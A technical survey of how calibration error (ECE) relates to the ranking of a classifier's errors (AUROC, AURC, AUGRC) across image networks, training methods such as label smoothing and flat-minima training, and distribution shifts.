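One temperature can calibrate a network better than another but rank its predictions slightly worse. Le Coz and colleagues also fitted T directly to whether each prediction was correct, which gave almost all networks a lower average confidence than the usual procedure. Average ECE fell further in every family of ImageNet networks. For ConvNeXt-L, it was 2.69 points instead of 4.02. But AUROC was lower than with the usual temperature on 25 of the 26 networks, though always by less than 0.005.

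#### Metric

Galil and colleagues report AUROC, and Rabanser and Papernot report E-AURC, which barely changes with the ranking when a classifier makes few errors. If 5% of predictions are wrong, an AUROC gain of 0.01 lowers E-AURC by only about 0.0005. The temperature-scaled WideResNet-50 had an E-AURC of 0.003 on CIFAR-10, so rounding could have hidden a real improvement. E-AURC's low sensitivity doesn't explain the results on CIFAR-100, where errors are more common and Le Coz and colleagues also found almost no change in AUROC.

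### Ensembles and self-adaptive training

Rabanser and Papernot also tested two methods that use more information than one network's raw scores. The first was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five networks trained from different random starting points. One network can give two images the same confidence even though the other four agree about the first image and disagree about the second. Averaging then gives the two images different confidences, which no function of the original confidence could do.

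The second was self-adaptive training. The network trains normally for the first half of the run. In the second half, the method revises the labels of uncertain examples and adds a class that means "abstain".

Ensembles reduced E-AURC the most, and self-adaptive training reduced it slightly. Both also improved ECE. Both methods change the classifier itself, so their effect on the confidence scores is harder to isolate than that of recalibration methods. Some of the ensemble's reduction may come from its higher accuracy, which E-AURC only partly corrects for.

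Rabanser and Papernot also tested ranking more directly, by training a small auxiliary network to predict a ResNet-18 classifier's errors from the 512 features the classifier computes just before its output. They then tracked how much the auxiliary network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew during training.

On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly grew for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling, but not for the ensemble or self-adaptive training. On Stanford Cars, it grew even more for the ordinary network, somewhat for self-adaptive training, and very little for the ensemble.

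Miscalibration alone can produce an advantage, as with Model C. But the advantage also grew for the temperature-scaled network, whose average calibration was much better, so the features probably contained information about errors that the recalibrated confidence left out. The experiment measures growth since the first round of training, so the auxiliary network could still have had an advantage where the line is flat.

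Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern with Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but not E-AURC, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies lowered both.

### Scores tuned for ranking

Ranking can also improve without retraining if the adjustment is optimised for ranking. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested this on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They computed a new confidence score from the raw class scores and chose its settings to minimise AURC on held-out images. One option was temperature scaling with T chosen to minimise AURC rather than to maximise the probability of the true class.

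Among the best was logit normalisation ("logit" is another name for a raw class score). If z is the list of raw scores for one input and z̄ is their average, the new score is

$$\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{\lVert z-\bar z\rVert_p},\qquad \lVert v\rVert_p=\Bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

where p is the number to tune. Doubling all the raw scores for an input would raise its ordinary confidence, but it leaves this score unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator both double. Earlier research had linked large raw scores to overconfidence. With p = 2, the two inputs in the temperature example get scores of 0.47 and 0.82. In effect the method gives each input its own temperature, so it can reorder inputs more freely than one temperature for the whole dataset can.

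Tuning had its most striking effect on EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the lowest AUROC of all the networks Galil and colleagues studied. With its ordinary confidence, the network's error rate never fell below 5%, however many images it declined, and at low coverage the rate rose as it declined more images. After tuning, it reached an error rate of 2% while answering 55.3% of images. The network with the highest AUROC, a ViT-L/16, reached the same error rate without tuning while answering 61.9%.

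Across the 84 classifiers, one simple confidence score reduced AURC, normalised for accuracy, by up to 62%. Tuning it required at most one labelled image per class. With this score, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed when allowed to abstain. Much of the difference in how well these networks ranked their errors therefore came from how they turned raw outputs into confidence, rather than from a lack of information about which images they were likely to get wrong. The gains persisted on test images that differed from the training data.

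Some methods add information that the raw scores lack. In one by Yuchi Liu and colleagues (2024), a second model sets a temperature for each image, using transformed versions of that image. The method improves AUROC, and Le Coz and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the transformations rather than to the loss function the method was designed around.

A normalised score is not a probability, so it does not directly measure how often predictions are right. But a strictly increasing function, such as the one Platt scaling fits, can convert it into a confidence without changing the order of the inputs. A user who needs both calibrated confidences and a good ranking of errors can therefore choose the score that ranks errors best and calibrate it afterwards.

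## Training methods that reduce calibration error

Recalibration adjusts the confidences of a trained network, while some other methods improve calibration during training. These methods can change every weight, so they can reorder the network's confidences much more freely than temperature scaling can. Several popular ones lower ECE but make confidence worse at separating the network's errors from its correct predictions. A few others improve both ECE and this separation.

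### Mixup, label smoothing and focal loss

An image classifier normally learns from labels that give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training continues to raise confidence on images that the network already classifies correctly. The network then tends to be overconfident on new images. Three common methods weaken this pressure:

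- Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, so is its label, and the loss is lowest when the network divides its probability in the same way.
- Label smoothing moves a little probability from the true class to the others. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.05, the true class gets 0.95 and each of the others gets 0.0056. A confidence above 0.95 then raises the loss.
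- Focal loss keeps the original labels but multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 3, this factor is 0.125 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.9. Images that the network already classifies confidently therefore have little effect on training.

### Lower ECE with a worse ranking

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether these methods help a network detect its mistakes. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ordinary training and each of the methods. The table gives error-detection AUROCs averaged over three runs.

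| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
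| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.853 | 0.856 |

Ordinary training has the highest AUROC in every row of the table, but other methods had lower ECE on CIFAR-10. Mixup lowered ECE from 4.14 to 2.97 points for ResNet110 and from 2.96 to 1.39 points for DenseNet. Focal loss gave even lower ECE, at 1.60 points for ResNet110 and 1.36 points for DenseNet. Choosing the DenseNet with the lowest ECE would therefore mean rejecting the one whose confidence scores best separate its errors from its correct predictions.

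The size of the harm varies. Label smoothing reduced AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 on CIFAR-100. Focal loss left ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, and mixup's effect on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was no larger than the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and their charts show a similar negative effect.

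#### Changes in accuracy

Retraining also changes which images the network gets wrong, so a lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean the confidence scores got worse. The published AURC and E-AURC values give a rough estimate of each network's error rate, because the difference between them depends only on that rate. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the estimates are about 6.3% with ordinary training, 5.8% with mixup, 6.1% with label smoothing and 6.8% with focal loss.

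Mixup therefore left about 42 fewer errors among the 10,000 test images. If it had corrected the 42 errors that were easiest to detect, and those images had kept their low confidence, AUROC would have fallen from 0.908 to about 0.897, but the measured value was 0.869. For label smoothing, the same calculation gives 0.905, compared with a measured 0.819. The net change in the number of errors is too small to explain either drop.

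However, a retrained network may correct hundreds of errors and make hundreds of new ones, and the new ones could be harder to detect. To rule this out, one could compare the original and retrained networks only on images that both classify correctly and images that both get wrong.

#### Which users lose most

Zhu and colleagues also report the share of errors accepted when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, this share was 45.0% with ordinary training and 44.8% with label smoothing. With either network, someone rechecking the images below the threshold would review about 800 of the 10,000 and find about 340 errors.

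Label smoothing made the errors above the threshold harder to distinguish from correct predictions. The errors below the threshold have lower confidence than at least 95% of correct predictions, so their contribution to AUROC can vary very little. The AUROC for the remaining errors must therefore be between 0.79 and 0.86 with ordinary training, but only between 0.60 and 0.66 with label smoothing. The smoothed network would work almost as well for an editor who rechecks only the least confident predictions, but much worse for a user who needs a set of predictions with very few errors.

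### Why the ranking gets worse

Zhu and colleagues found that mixup and label smoothing lower confidence on correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so the confidence scores of the two groups overlap more. As evidence, they show that ECE on correct predictions alone went up. But accuracy within that group is always 1, so this ECE equals 1 minus the network's average confidence on those predictions. It must be above zero for any calibrated network that makes errors.

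AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so these training methods must lower it by reducing some confidences more than others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the methods penalise confidence on all images and so erase information about how hard each one is.

#### The gradient argument

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) offers a more specific explanation for label smoothing, based on how training changes the raw score of the network's predicted class. Let p be the network's confidence in that class, Q the probability that the prediction is correct, K the number of classes and α the smoothing level, here spread over all K classes.

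1. Ordinary training pushes the score up or down in proportion to Q − p, the difference between the target probability and the current one.
2. Label smoothing changes the target to (1 − α)Q + α/K, so the push becomes (1 − α)Q + α/K − p.
3. Subtracting the second push from the first gives the extra downward push caused by smoothing:

$$\alpha\left(Q-\frac1K\right).$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing's extra downward push on the top score is 0.09 when the prediction is certain to be right, 0.04 when it has a 50% chance of being right, and −0.01 (a slight upward push) when it is certain to be wrong. Label smoothing therefore suppresses the top score most on the inputs where high confidence is most justified.

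If the network fitted the smoothed targets exactly, its confidence would be (1 − α)Q + α/K, which still rises with Q, so the order would not change. Xia and colleagues argue that the harm arises because networks fit some inputs better than others. Suppose a network trained without label smoothing gives a confidence of 0.99 to a correct prediction and 0.95 to a wrong one. A network trained with label smoothing might fit the first input well and give it about 0.90, but fit the second badly and still give it 0.95. The error would then rank above the correct prediction. This is a likely cause, but their argument can't be used to predict how large the effect will be.

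#### Tests that varied only the smoothing level

Xia and colleagues varied only α between training runs. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They left out mixup because it also alters the labels.

More smoothing made selective classification worse. The smoothed networks sometimes had slightly lower error rates than unsmoothed networks when they answered almost everything, but they had higher error rates as coverage decreased. On ImageNet, none of the smoothed networks could reach a 1% error rate without declining to classify nearly every image.

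One street scene comes close to a comparison of the ordinary and smoothed networks on errors they share. Both labelled part of a pavement as road, but the smoothed network was far more confident there. Because both were wrong in that region, a change in which pixels were wrong can't explain the difference in confidence. However, this is a single scene chosen as an illustration.

Label smoothing may also explain some of the poor rankings among published ImageNet networks. Xia and colleagues found that it had been used to train many of the networks that performed unexpectedly badly in the studies by Galil and colleagues and by Cattelan and Silva. Because label smoothing tends to raise accuracy, developers of ImageNet networks often use it by default without mentioning it in their papers. Logit normalisation, the adjustment that Cattelan and Silva tested, largely reversed the damage in the new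 experiments.

Training a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs can cause a similar problem. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier study to methods that detect images belonging to none of the training classes. Many of these methods also lowered the network's confidence on familiar images it classified correctly, which made its errors on other familiar images harder to detect.

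### Can suitable calibration help?

In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) dispute the idea that calibration generally harms error detection. They argue that many methods overcorrect, turning an overconfident network into an underconfident one. Instead of retraining the network, they adjust it after training with a form of temperature scaling that uses a separate temperature for each class, so it can raise confidence for some classes and lower it for others.

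The comparison with other methods used a ResNet-50 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The last column shows whether each method was more accurate than the ordinary network on the images that remained as the least certain predictions were removed.

| Method | ECE (points) | Accuracy on all images | Better than ordinary when abstaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.77 | 64.8% | – |
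| Temperature scaling | 1.40 | 64.8% | Yes |
| Temperature for each class | 1.05 | 64.9% | Yes |
| Label smoothing | 3.07 | 65.5% | No |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 1.86 | 64.7% | No |
| Focal loss | 3.10 | 63.2% | No |
| Sample-dependent focal loss | 2.84 | 63.9% | No |

All six methods lowered ECE, but only the two that did not change the network's weights improved its performance when abstaining. Label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind once 5% of the images were removed. These results support the claim that calibration can help, but they are also consistent with what Zhu and colleagues found about training methods.

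Ao and colleagues report curves rather than AUROCs, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. They also ranked predictions by entropy, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes, rather than by the highest probability. Separate temperatures can change which class gets the highest probability, so their method may change which predictions are wrong.

### Flat minima

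Zhu and colleagues did find a way of retraining networks that improved both measures. Training searches for weights that make the loss low. In a flat minimum, the loss stays low when those weights change slightly, while in a sharp minimum it rises quickly. A correct prediction with a large margin over the other classes is more likely to survive small changes in the weights, so they expected networks at flat minima to separate correct predictions from errors more clearly.

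Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) are two existing training techniques. SAM finds the small change in the weights that raises the loss most, then updates the network to reduce the loss at that point. SWA averages the weights from several stages late in training. Correctness ranking loss (CRL), included for comparison, directly trains the network to assign higher confidence to examples it has classified correctly more often during training.

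| Training | ResNet110, CIFAR-10: ECE (points) | AUROC | WideResNet, CIFAR-100: ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14 | 0.908 | 7.19 | 0.878 |
| CRL | 1.65 | 0.929 | 3.93 | 0.888 |
| SAM | 1.86 | 0.937 | 4.97 | 0.888 |
| SWA | 1.33 | 0.937 | 7.61 | 0.892 |
| SAM and SWA | 0.50 | 0.938 | 6.07 | 0.895 |

The combination of SAM and SWA lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all four networks on both CIFAR datasets. Improving calibration during training therefore doesn't have to worsen error ranking. But lower ECE doesn't always mean better ranking. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SWA improved AUROC although it raised ECE, and CRL had the lowest ECE but a lower AUROC than the combination.

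The combined method also made the networks more accurate. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the published AURC and E-AURC imply that the error rate fell from about 20.1% to 18.8%. Some of the gain in AUROC could therefore come from a change in which images the networks misclassified. On a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and other corruptions, ResNet110's average AUROC also rose, from 0.795 to 0.847.

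Zhu and colleagues also found that AUROC could fall late in ordinary training while test accuracy was still rising. Stopping early would preserve the better ranking but leave accuracy lower. Flat-minima training greatly reduced this late decline. However, label smoothing still made selective classification worse in Xia and colleagues' vision transformers, all of which were trained with SAM, a flat-minima method.

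### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of another, the teacher. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet networks that had the same architecture and training except for one method. Distillation improved both AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset or learning from partly labelled data. It almost always raised AUROC, and helped even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both measures.

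Like label smoothing, distillation replaces labels of 0 and 1 with less extreme probabilities. Label smoothing uses the same probabilities for every image in a class, while a teacher model can give 0.98 to a clear photograph of a cat and 0.6 to a blurred one, so the student can learn which images are difficult. This could explain the different results, although Galil and colleagues' comparisons don't test it.

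Class-wise self-distillation trains a network to give similar probabilities to different images of the same class. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, it harmed the ranking, reducing ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.859.

Distillation also changes accuracy, and Galil and colleagues used already trained networks from public collections. Their matched pairs control for many other differences, but they don't show whether the student ranks the same errors better or makes errors that are easier to detect.

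### Extra losses in VOLTA

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, tested whether a classifier needs several additional training losses to be well calibrated. Their classifier takes features from a fixed, pre-trained image network and compares them with a learned reference point for each class. The full version has four losses besides cross-entropy:

- a margin loss, which widens the gap between the two most similar classes;
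- a reconstruction loss, which makes the network reproduce the reference points;
- a diversity loss, which keeps the reference points apart;
- a contrastive loss, which groups images of the same class.

On CIFAR-10, the full version had an ECE of 2.44 points. Removing one loss at a time gave ECEs between 2.25 and 2.38 points, and accuracy stayed between 86.1% and 86.4%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but three runs per version may be too few to detect small effects. The extra losses seem to do little for calibration on this dataset. Their effect on error ranking remains unknown, because the experiment's AUROC measures how well the classifier separates CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images.

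On CIFAR-100, a simplified version without the four losses was better calibrated than the most accurate competing method (ECE of 1.69 points against 3.13) and better at selective classification (AURC of 0.129 against 0.157). It was also more accurate, which by itself lowers AURC, but its AURC was still lower after subtracting the unavoidable part (about 0.066 against 0.077).

Better calibration may not explain VOLTA's AURC. Unlike its competitor, VOLTA used features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Its ECE and AURC also come from different confidence scores, one with a fitted temperature and the other with a temperature fixed at 0.1. With 100 classes, changing the temperature can change how the images rank by confidence.

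Ray and Srivastava also give a proof that every misclassified image receives an uncertainty of at least

$$1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\tau}},$$

where Δ is how much more similar the image is to the predicted class than to the true one, and τ is the temperature. This would guarantee an uncertainty of at least 0.5 for every error, but the last step of the proof reverses a sign. The correct lower bound is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)). With Δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it is 0.007 instead of 0.993, so VOLTA can still be almost certain of a wrong answer.

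## Correlations across hundreds of image classifiers

Many people choose a classifier from a public collection instead of training or recalibrating one. If published models with lower ECE tended to have higher error-detection AUROC, a model chosen for its low ECE would usually also give its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions. Galil and colleagues measured both on ImageNet for 523 pre-trained networks, using 15 bins for ECE. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85.

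Overall, better-calibrated networks tended to rank their errors better (the Spearman correlation between ECE and AUROC was −0.44), but families of networks differed widely. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, which are convolutional networks. Among 28 XCiTs (vision transformers) trained without distillation, it was +0.76, so the better-calibrated networks tended to rank their errors worse.

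### What the correlations mean for choosing a model

Suppose someone draws two networks at random from a group and keeps the one with lower ECE. The correlation ρ gives a rough estimate of how often that network also has the higher AUROC. If ECE and AUROC follow a joint bell curve, perhaps after stretching their scales, the probability is

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

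| Group | Networks | Correlation of ECE and AUROC | Chance that the network with lower ECE has the higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 523 | −0.44 | 65% |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.74 | 77% |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | +0.76 | 22% |

Choosing the network with the lower ECE beats a coin flip by about 15 percentage points in the whole collection. Among the XCiTs it does much worse than a coin flip, so choosing the network with the higher ECE would work better. Overall, ViT-T/16, a very small vision transformer, had the lowest ECE, at 0.0054, while the much larger ViT-L/16 had the highest AUROC, at 0.885.

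Chance is unlikely to explain the opposite signs. If the networks were independent samples, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.87 to −0.52 for the ResNets and from 0.53 to 0.89 for the XCiTs. But networks in one family share much of their design and training data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### How a pooled correlation can hide opposite ones

In a hypothetical example, one family of three networks has ECEs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 and AUROCs of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. A second family of three has ECEs of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 and AUROCs of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. Within each family, AUROC rises with ECE, so their Spearman correlation is +1. Across all six networks it is −0.54, because every network in the first family has lower ECE and higher AUROC than every network in the second.

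The ImageNet collection contains gaps of this kind. One group of vision transformers did better than all other networks on both ECE and AUROC, while the EfficientNet-V2 and GENet families did badly on both. Such gaps make the pooled correlation more negative, whatever the correlation within each family. The figure of −0.44 is therefore useful for choosing between unrelated networks, but it is a poor guide for choosing a size once the design is settled.

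### Accuracy, size and training

Across the whole collection, accuracy doesn't seem to produce a correlation between ECE and AUROC, since its own correlation was 0.03 with AUROC and close to zero with ECE. But within families, accuracy often matters a great deal. In the table, calibration means ECE with its sign reversed, so higher is better for both calibration and AUROC.

| Family | Networks | Accuracy and AUROC | Accuracy and calibration |
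|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.03 | −0.98 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |

Galil and colleagues give such figures for families with as few as four networks. Figures for families that small mean little, because four networks with unrelated scores would show a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve.

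A partial correlation estimates how two quantities x and y would be related if a third, z, stayed fixed:

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}.$$

For the undistilled XCiTs, holding accuracy fixed reduces the correlation between ECE and AUROC from 0.76 to about 0.46, and holding the number of parameters fixed reduces it to about 0.08. Larger XCiTs were better calibrated but worse at ranking their errors. Size accounts for almost the whole correlation, so the correlation is not evidence that good calibration damages the ranking. Choosing an XCiT by its ECE would still tend to select a large one with a poor ranking. For the ResNets, holding either accuracy or size fixed leaves the correlation between −0.72 and −0.75, so something else must explain it.

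Training can matter as much as architecture. Distillation usually improved both measures and also changed how they varied with model size. The correlation between size and AUROC was −0.79 for ordinary XCiTs and +0.35 for distilled ones. Among vision transformers of the original design, three training recipes produced excellent rankings and four did not. Pretraining, optimiser choice and data augmentation did not explain the difference. Label smoothing does harm in controlled experiments, but it can't explain the difference either, because all three successful recipes used it, as did three of the other four. The successful recipes processed more images per training step (4,096, compared with at most 2,048), but Galil and colleagues doubt that this would have such a large effect.

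The scale of a network's raw scores may also affect both measures, since temperature scaling often improved both. Part of the −0.44 correlation may therefore come from differences in the temperatures the networks needed.

### Measurement error in ECE and AUROC

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. On 50,000 images with 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated network whose confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.005 from chance alone. Real networks have confidences near 1 on many images, which reduces this noise, but ranking the best-calibrated networks by ECE is still unreliable. Noise matters less across the whole collection because ECE varies much more there.

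Rounding can distort AUROC while leaving ECE almost unchanged. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues computed a vision transformer's confidences on CIFAR-10 at different numerical precisions. At the usual 32 bits, a probability within about one ten-millionth of 1 can round to exactly 1. This happened to 82% of the predictions, which then tied with one another, and AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.949 at 64 bits. ECE was practically the same because rounding changed the confidences so little. The convolutional network was less often nearly certain, and its AUROC on the same dataset barely fell.

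### Why AURC gives a different answer

A correlation between ECE and AURC does not show whether classifiers with low calibration error are better at identifying their own errors, because AURC also improves with accuracy. A classifier that errs on 4% of inputs and gives every input the same confidence has an AURC of 0.04, even though its confidence contains no information about which predictions are wrong. A classifier that errs on 30% of inputs but gives every error lower confidence than every correct prediction has a worse AURC, 0.050.

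ECE can therefore appear related to selective classification only because it is related to accuracy. In the RegNetY family, more accurate networks were almost always worse calibrated, but accuracy had almost no relation to how well they ranked their errors (AUROC). Since higher accuracy tends to lower AURC, networks in that family with low ECE would probably have high (worse) AURC.

EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer that Galil and colleagues also tested. But ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% accuracy whenever it answered for fewer than half of the images, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never exceeded 95% with its ordinary confidence. Someone who needed that level of accuracy would have chosen the wrong network by relying on AURC.

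### The dispute over ranking metrics

#### AUROC or AURC

Ding and colleagues argue that AUROC is misleading when models make different predictions. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and made artificial copies of it. In each copy, they turned some of the least confident correct predictions into errors and left every confidence unchanged.

| Correct predictions turned into errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
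|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.00438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.00439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.00456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.00605 |

The last copy has the best AUROC, but the original has the best AURC. Every copy keeps the original network's hard-to-detect errors, but the added errors all have low confidence, so the average error becomes easier to detect. At any confidence threshold, the original is at least as accurate as the copies on accepted inputs, so nobody would gain by using a copy.

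Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's confidence is unlikely to stay the same if its prediction changes. They add that in their own collection, inaccurate networks did not tend to have higher AUROC, and the network with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that the effect didn't drive their results. They also argue that a copy with an AUROC of 1 would be more useful, since its confidence would separate all its mistakes from its correct predictions. That argument is weaker, because the original could accept the same inputs and be right on all of them.

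Their example in favour of AUROC concerns stock predictions. One model is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Another is right 40% of the time, with confidence 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. An investor who can decline trades could avoid every mistake by following the second model only when its confidence is 0.6. The second model has a better AUROC than the first (1 against 0.5), but a worse ECE (0.4 against 0) and a worse AURC (0.23 against 0.05).

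Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because some ways of computing confidence also change the classifier. On CIFAR-100, they compared ConfidNet, an added network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class, with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 50 runs of a classifier with random parts switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC, 0.889 against 0.875. But dropout raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5% and had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073. For a user who wants few undetected errors, dropout is the better choice here, although AUROC alone would favor ConfidNet.

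AUROC and AURC conflict less when models have equal accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove that, in this case, one model's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its risk–coverage curve is never above the other's. The two metrics can therefore rank the models differently only if the curves cross.

#### AUGRC

AURC gives heavy weight to confident errors. If N predictions are ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank k counts towards the error rate of the top k predictions, the top k + 1 and so on up to all N, so it adds (1/k + … + 1/N)/N to AURC. With 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 adds about eleven times as much as one at rank 500.

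Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this weighting. Their team includes Jaeger, who had earlier recommended AURC. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, and lower is better. An error in first place then adds only twice as much as one in position 500. If μ is accuracy,

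$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,\mu(1-\mu)+\tfrac12(1-\mu)^2.$$

Twice this value is the probability that two randomly drawn predictions are both wrong, or that exactly one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The formula guarantees that AUGRC improves if either accuracy or AUROC improves while the other stays fixed. For a calibrated model, combining it with the earlier identity for AUROC gives

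$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\tfrac12(1-\mu)-\tfrac14E|S_1-S_2|,$$

where the last term again contains the average gap between two confidences. Zero ECE is therefore compatible with a wide range of AUGRCs.

The formula gives an AUGRC of about 0.0039 for the first three DenseNets and 0.0043 for the fourth. AUGRC barely penalises the added errors because a selective classifier would accept them only at nearly full coverage.

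Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the score with the better AURC had both lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Four of the other score's 446 errors were among roughly the most confident quarter of its predictions, which was enough to worsen its AURC. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure faults in the labels. But even a few confident errors may matter to a user who accepts only the most confident predictions.

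AUGRC reflects accuracy as well as ranking, by design. The classifier with constant confidence and 4% errors has an AUGRC of 0.02, which is better than the 0.045 of the perfect ranker with 30% errors. Subtracting the best possible value leaves (1 − AUROC)μ(1 − μ), which still depends on accuracy. E-AURC also depends on accuracy and, like AURC, gives heavy weight to confident errors. AUROC is the most direct measure of how well a model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones, provided accuracy is reported beside it. AURC and AUGRC are better for choosing a complete system.

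### Confidence scores across datasets and shifts

Networks compared with one another often differ in many aspects of design and training. Jaeger and colleagues instead kept these as similar as possible and varied the confidence score. They tested twelve scores on convolutional networks and a smaller set on vision transformers, using six image datasets. No specialised method beat the highest softmax probability, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, across the realistic range of test conditions. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar classes did best mainly when the images were very different from the training data.

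Some scores had similar ECEs but ranked errors very differently. The table includes CAMELYON, a set of tissue images, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet photographs into 13 broad classes. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Both scores in each pair come from classifiers with the same accuracy.

| Dataset and classifier | Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
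|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, convolutional | Highest probability | 0.01 | 0.892 |
| CAMELYON, convolutional | ConfidNet | 0.05 | 0.956 |
| CAMELYON, transformer | Highest probability | 0.00 | 0.981 |
| CAMELYON, transformer | Mahalanobis | 0.00 | 0.779 |
| BREEDS, transformer | Highest probability | 0.02 | 0.943 |
| BREEDS, transformer | Mahalanobis | 0.00 | 0.852 |

Only the Mahalanobis score received Platt scaling, because its values don't naturally lie between 0 and 1. Comparing the ECEs is therefore not a fair way to judge how well calibrated each method is before scaling. The results do show that a score can have an ECE near zero and still be much worse than another at ranking errors. On CAMELYON the transformer was right 99.6% of the time, so any score that stayed close to 99.6% would have a very low ECE.

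When the test data changed, ECE and AUROC usually moved together. These results are for the highest softmax probability of the convolutional networks.

| Dataset and change | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.937 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.874 | 0.808 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.938 | 0.780 |
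| CAMELYON, other hospitals | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.892 | 0.712 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs, other cameras | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.891 | 0.903 |

Unfamiliar classes broke the pattern. When the researchers mixed photographs of house numbers into the CIFAR-10 test, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.57, but AUROC also rose, from 0.937 to 0.958. The network had no correct class for a house number, so every such prediction was wrong and most were overconfident. Their confidence was still usually lower than that of correct predictions on CIFAR-10 images. (For this test, the researchers left out the network's errors on familiar images.)

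A user can also set a threshold without calibrated scores. Jaeger and colleagues used held-out CIFAR-100 images to find a ConfidNet threshold at which no more than 15% of accepted predictions should be wrong. The error rate stayed within that limit on ordinary test images but exceeded it as image corruption increased.

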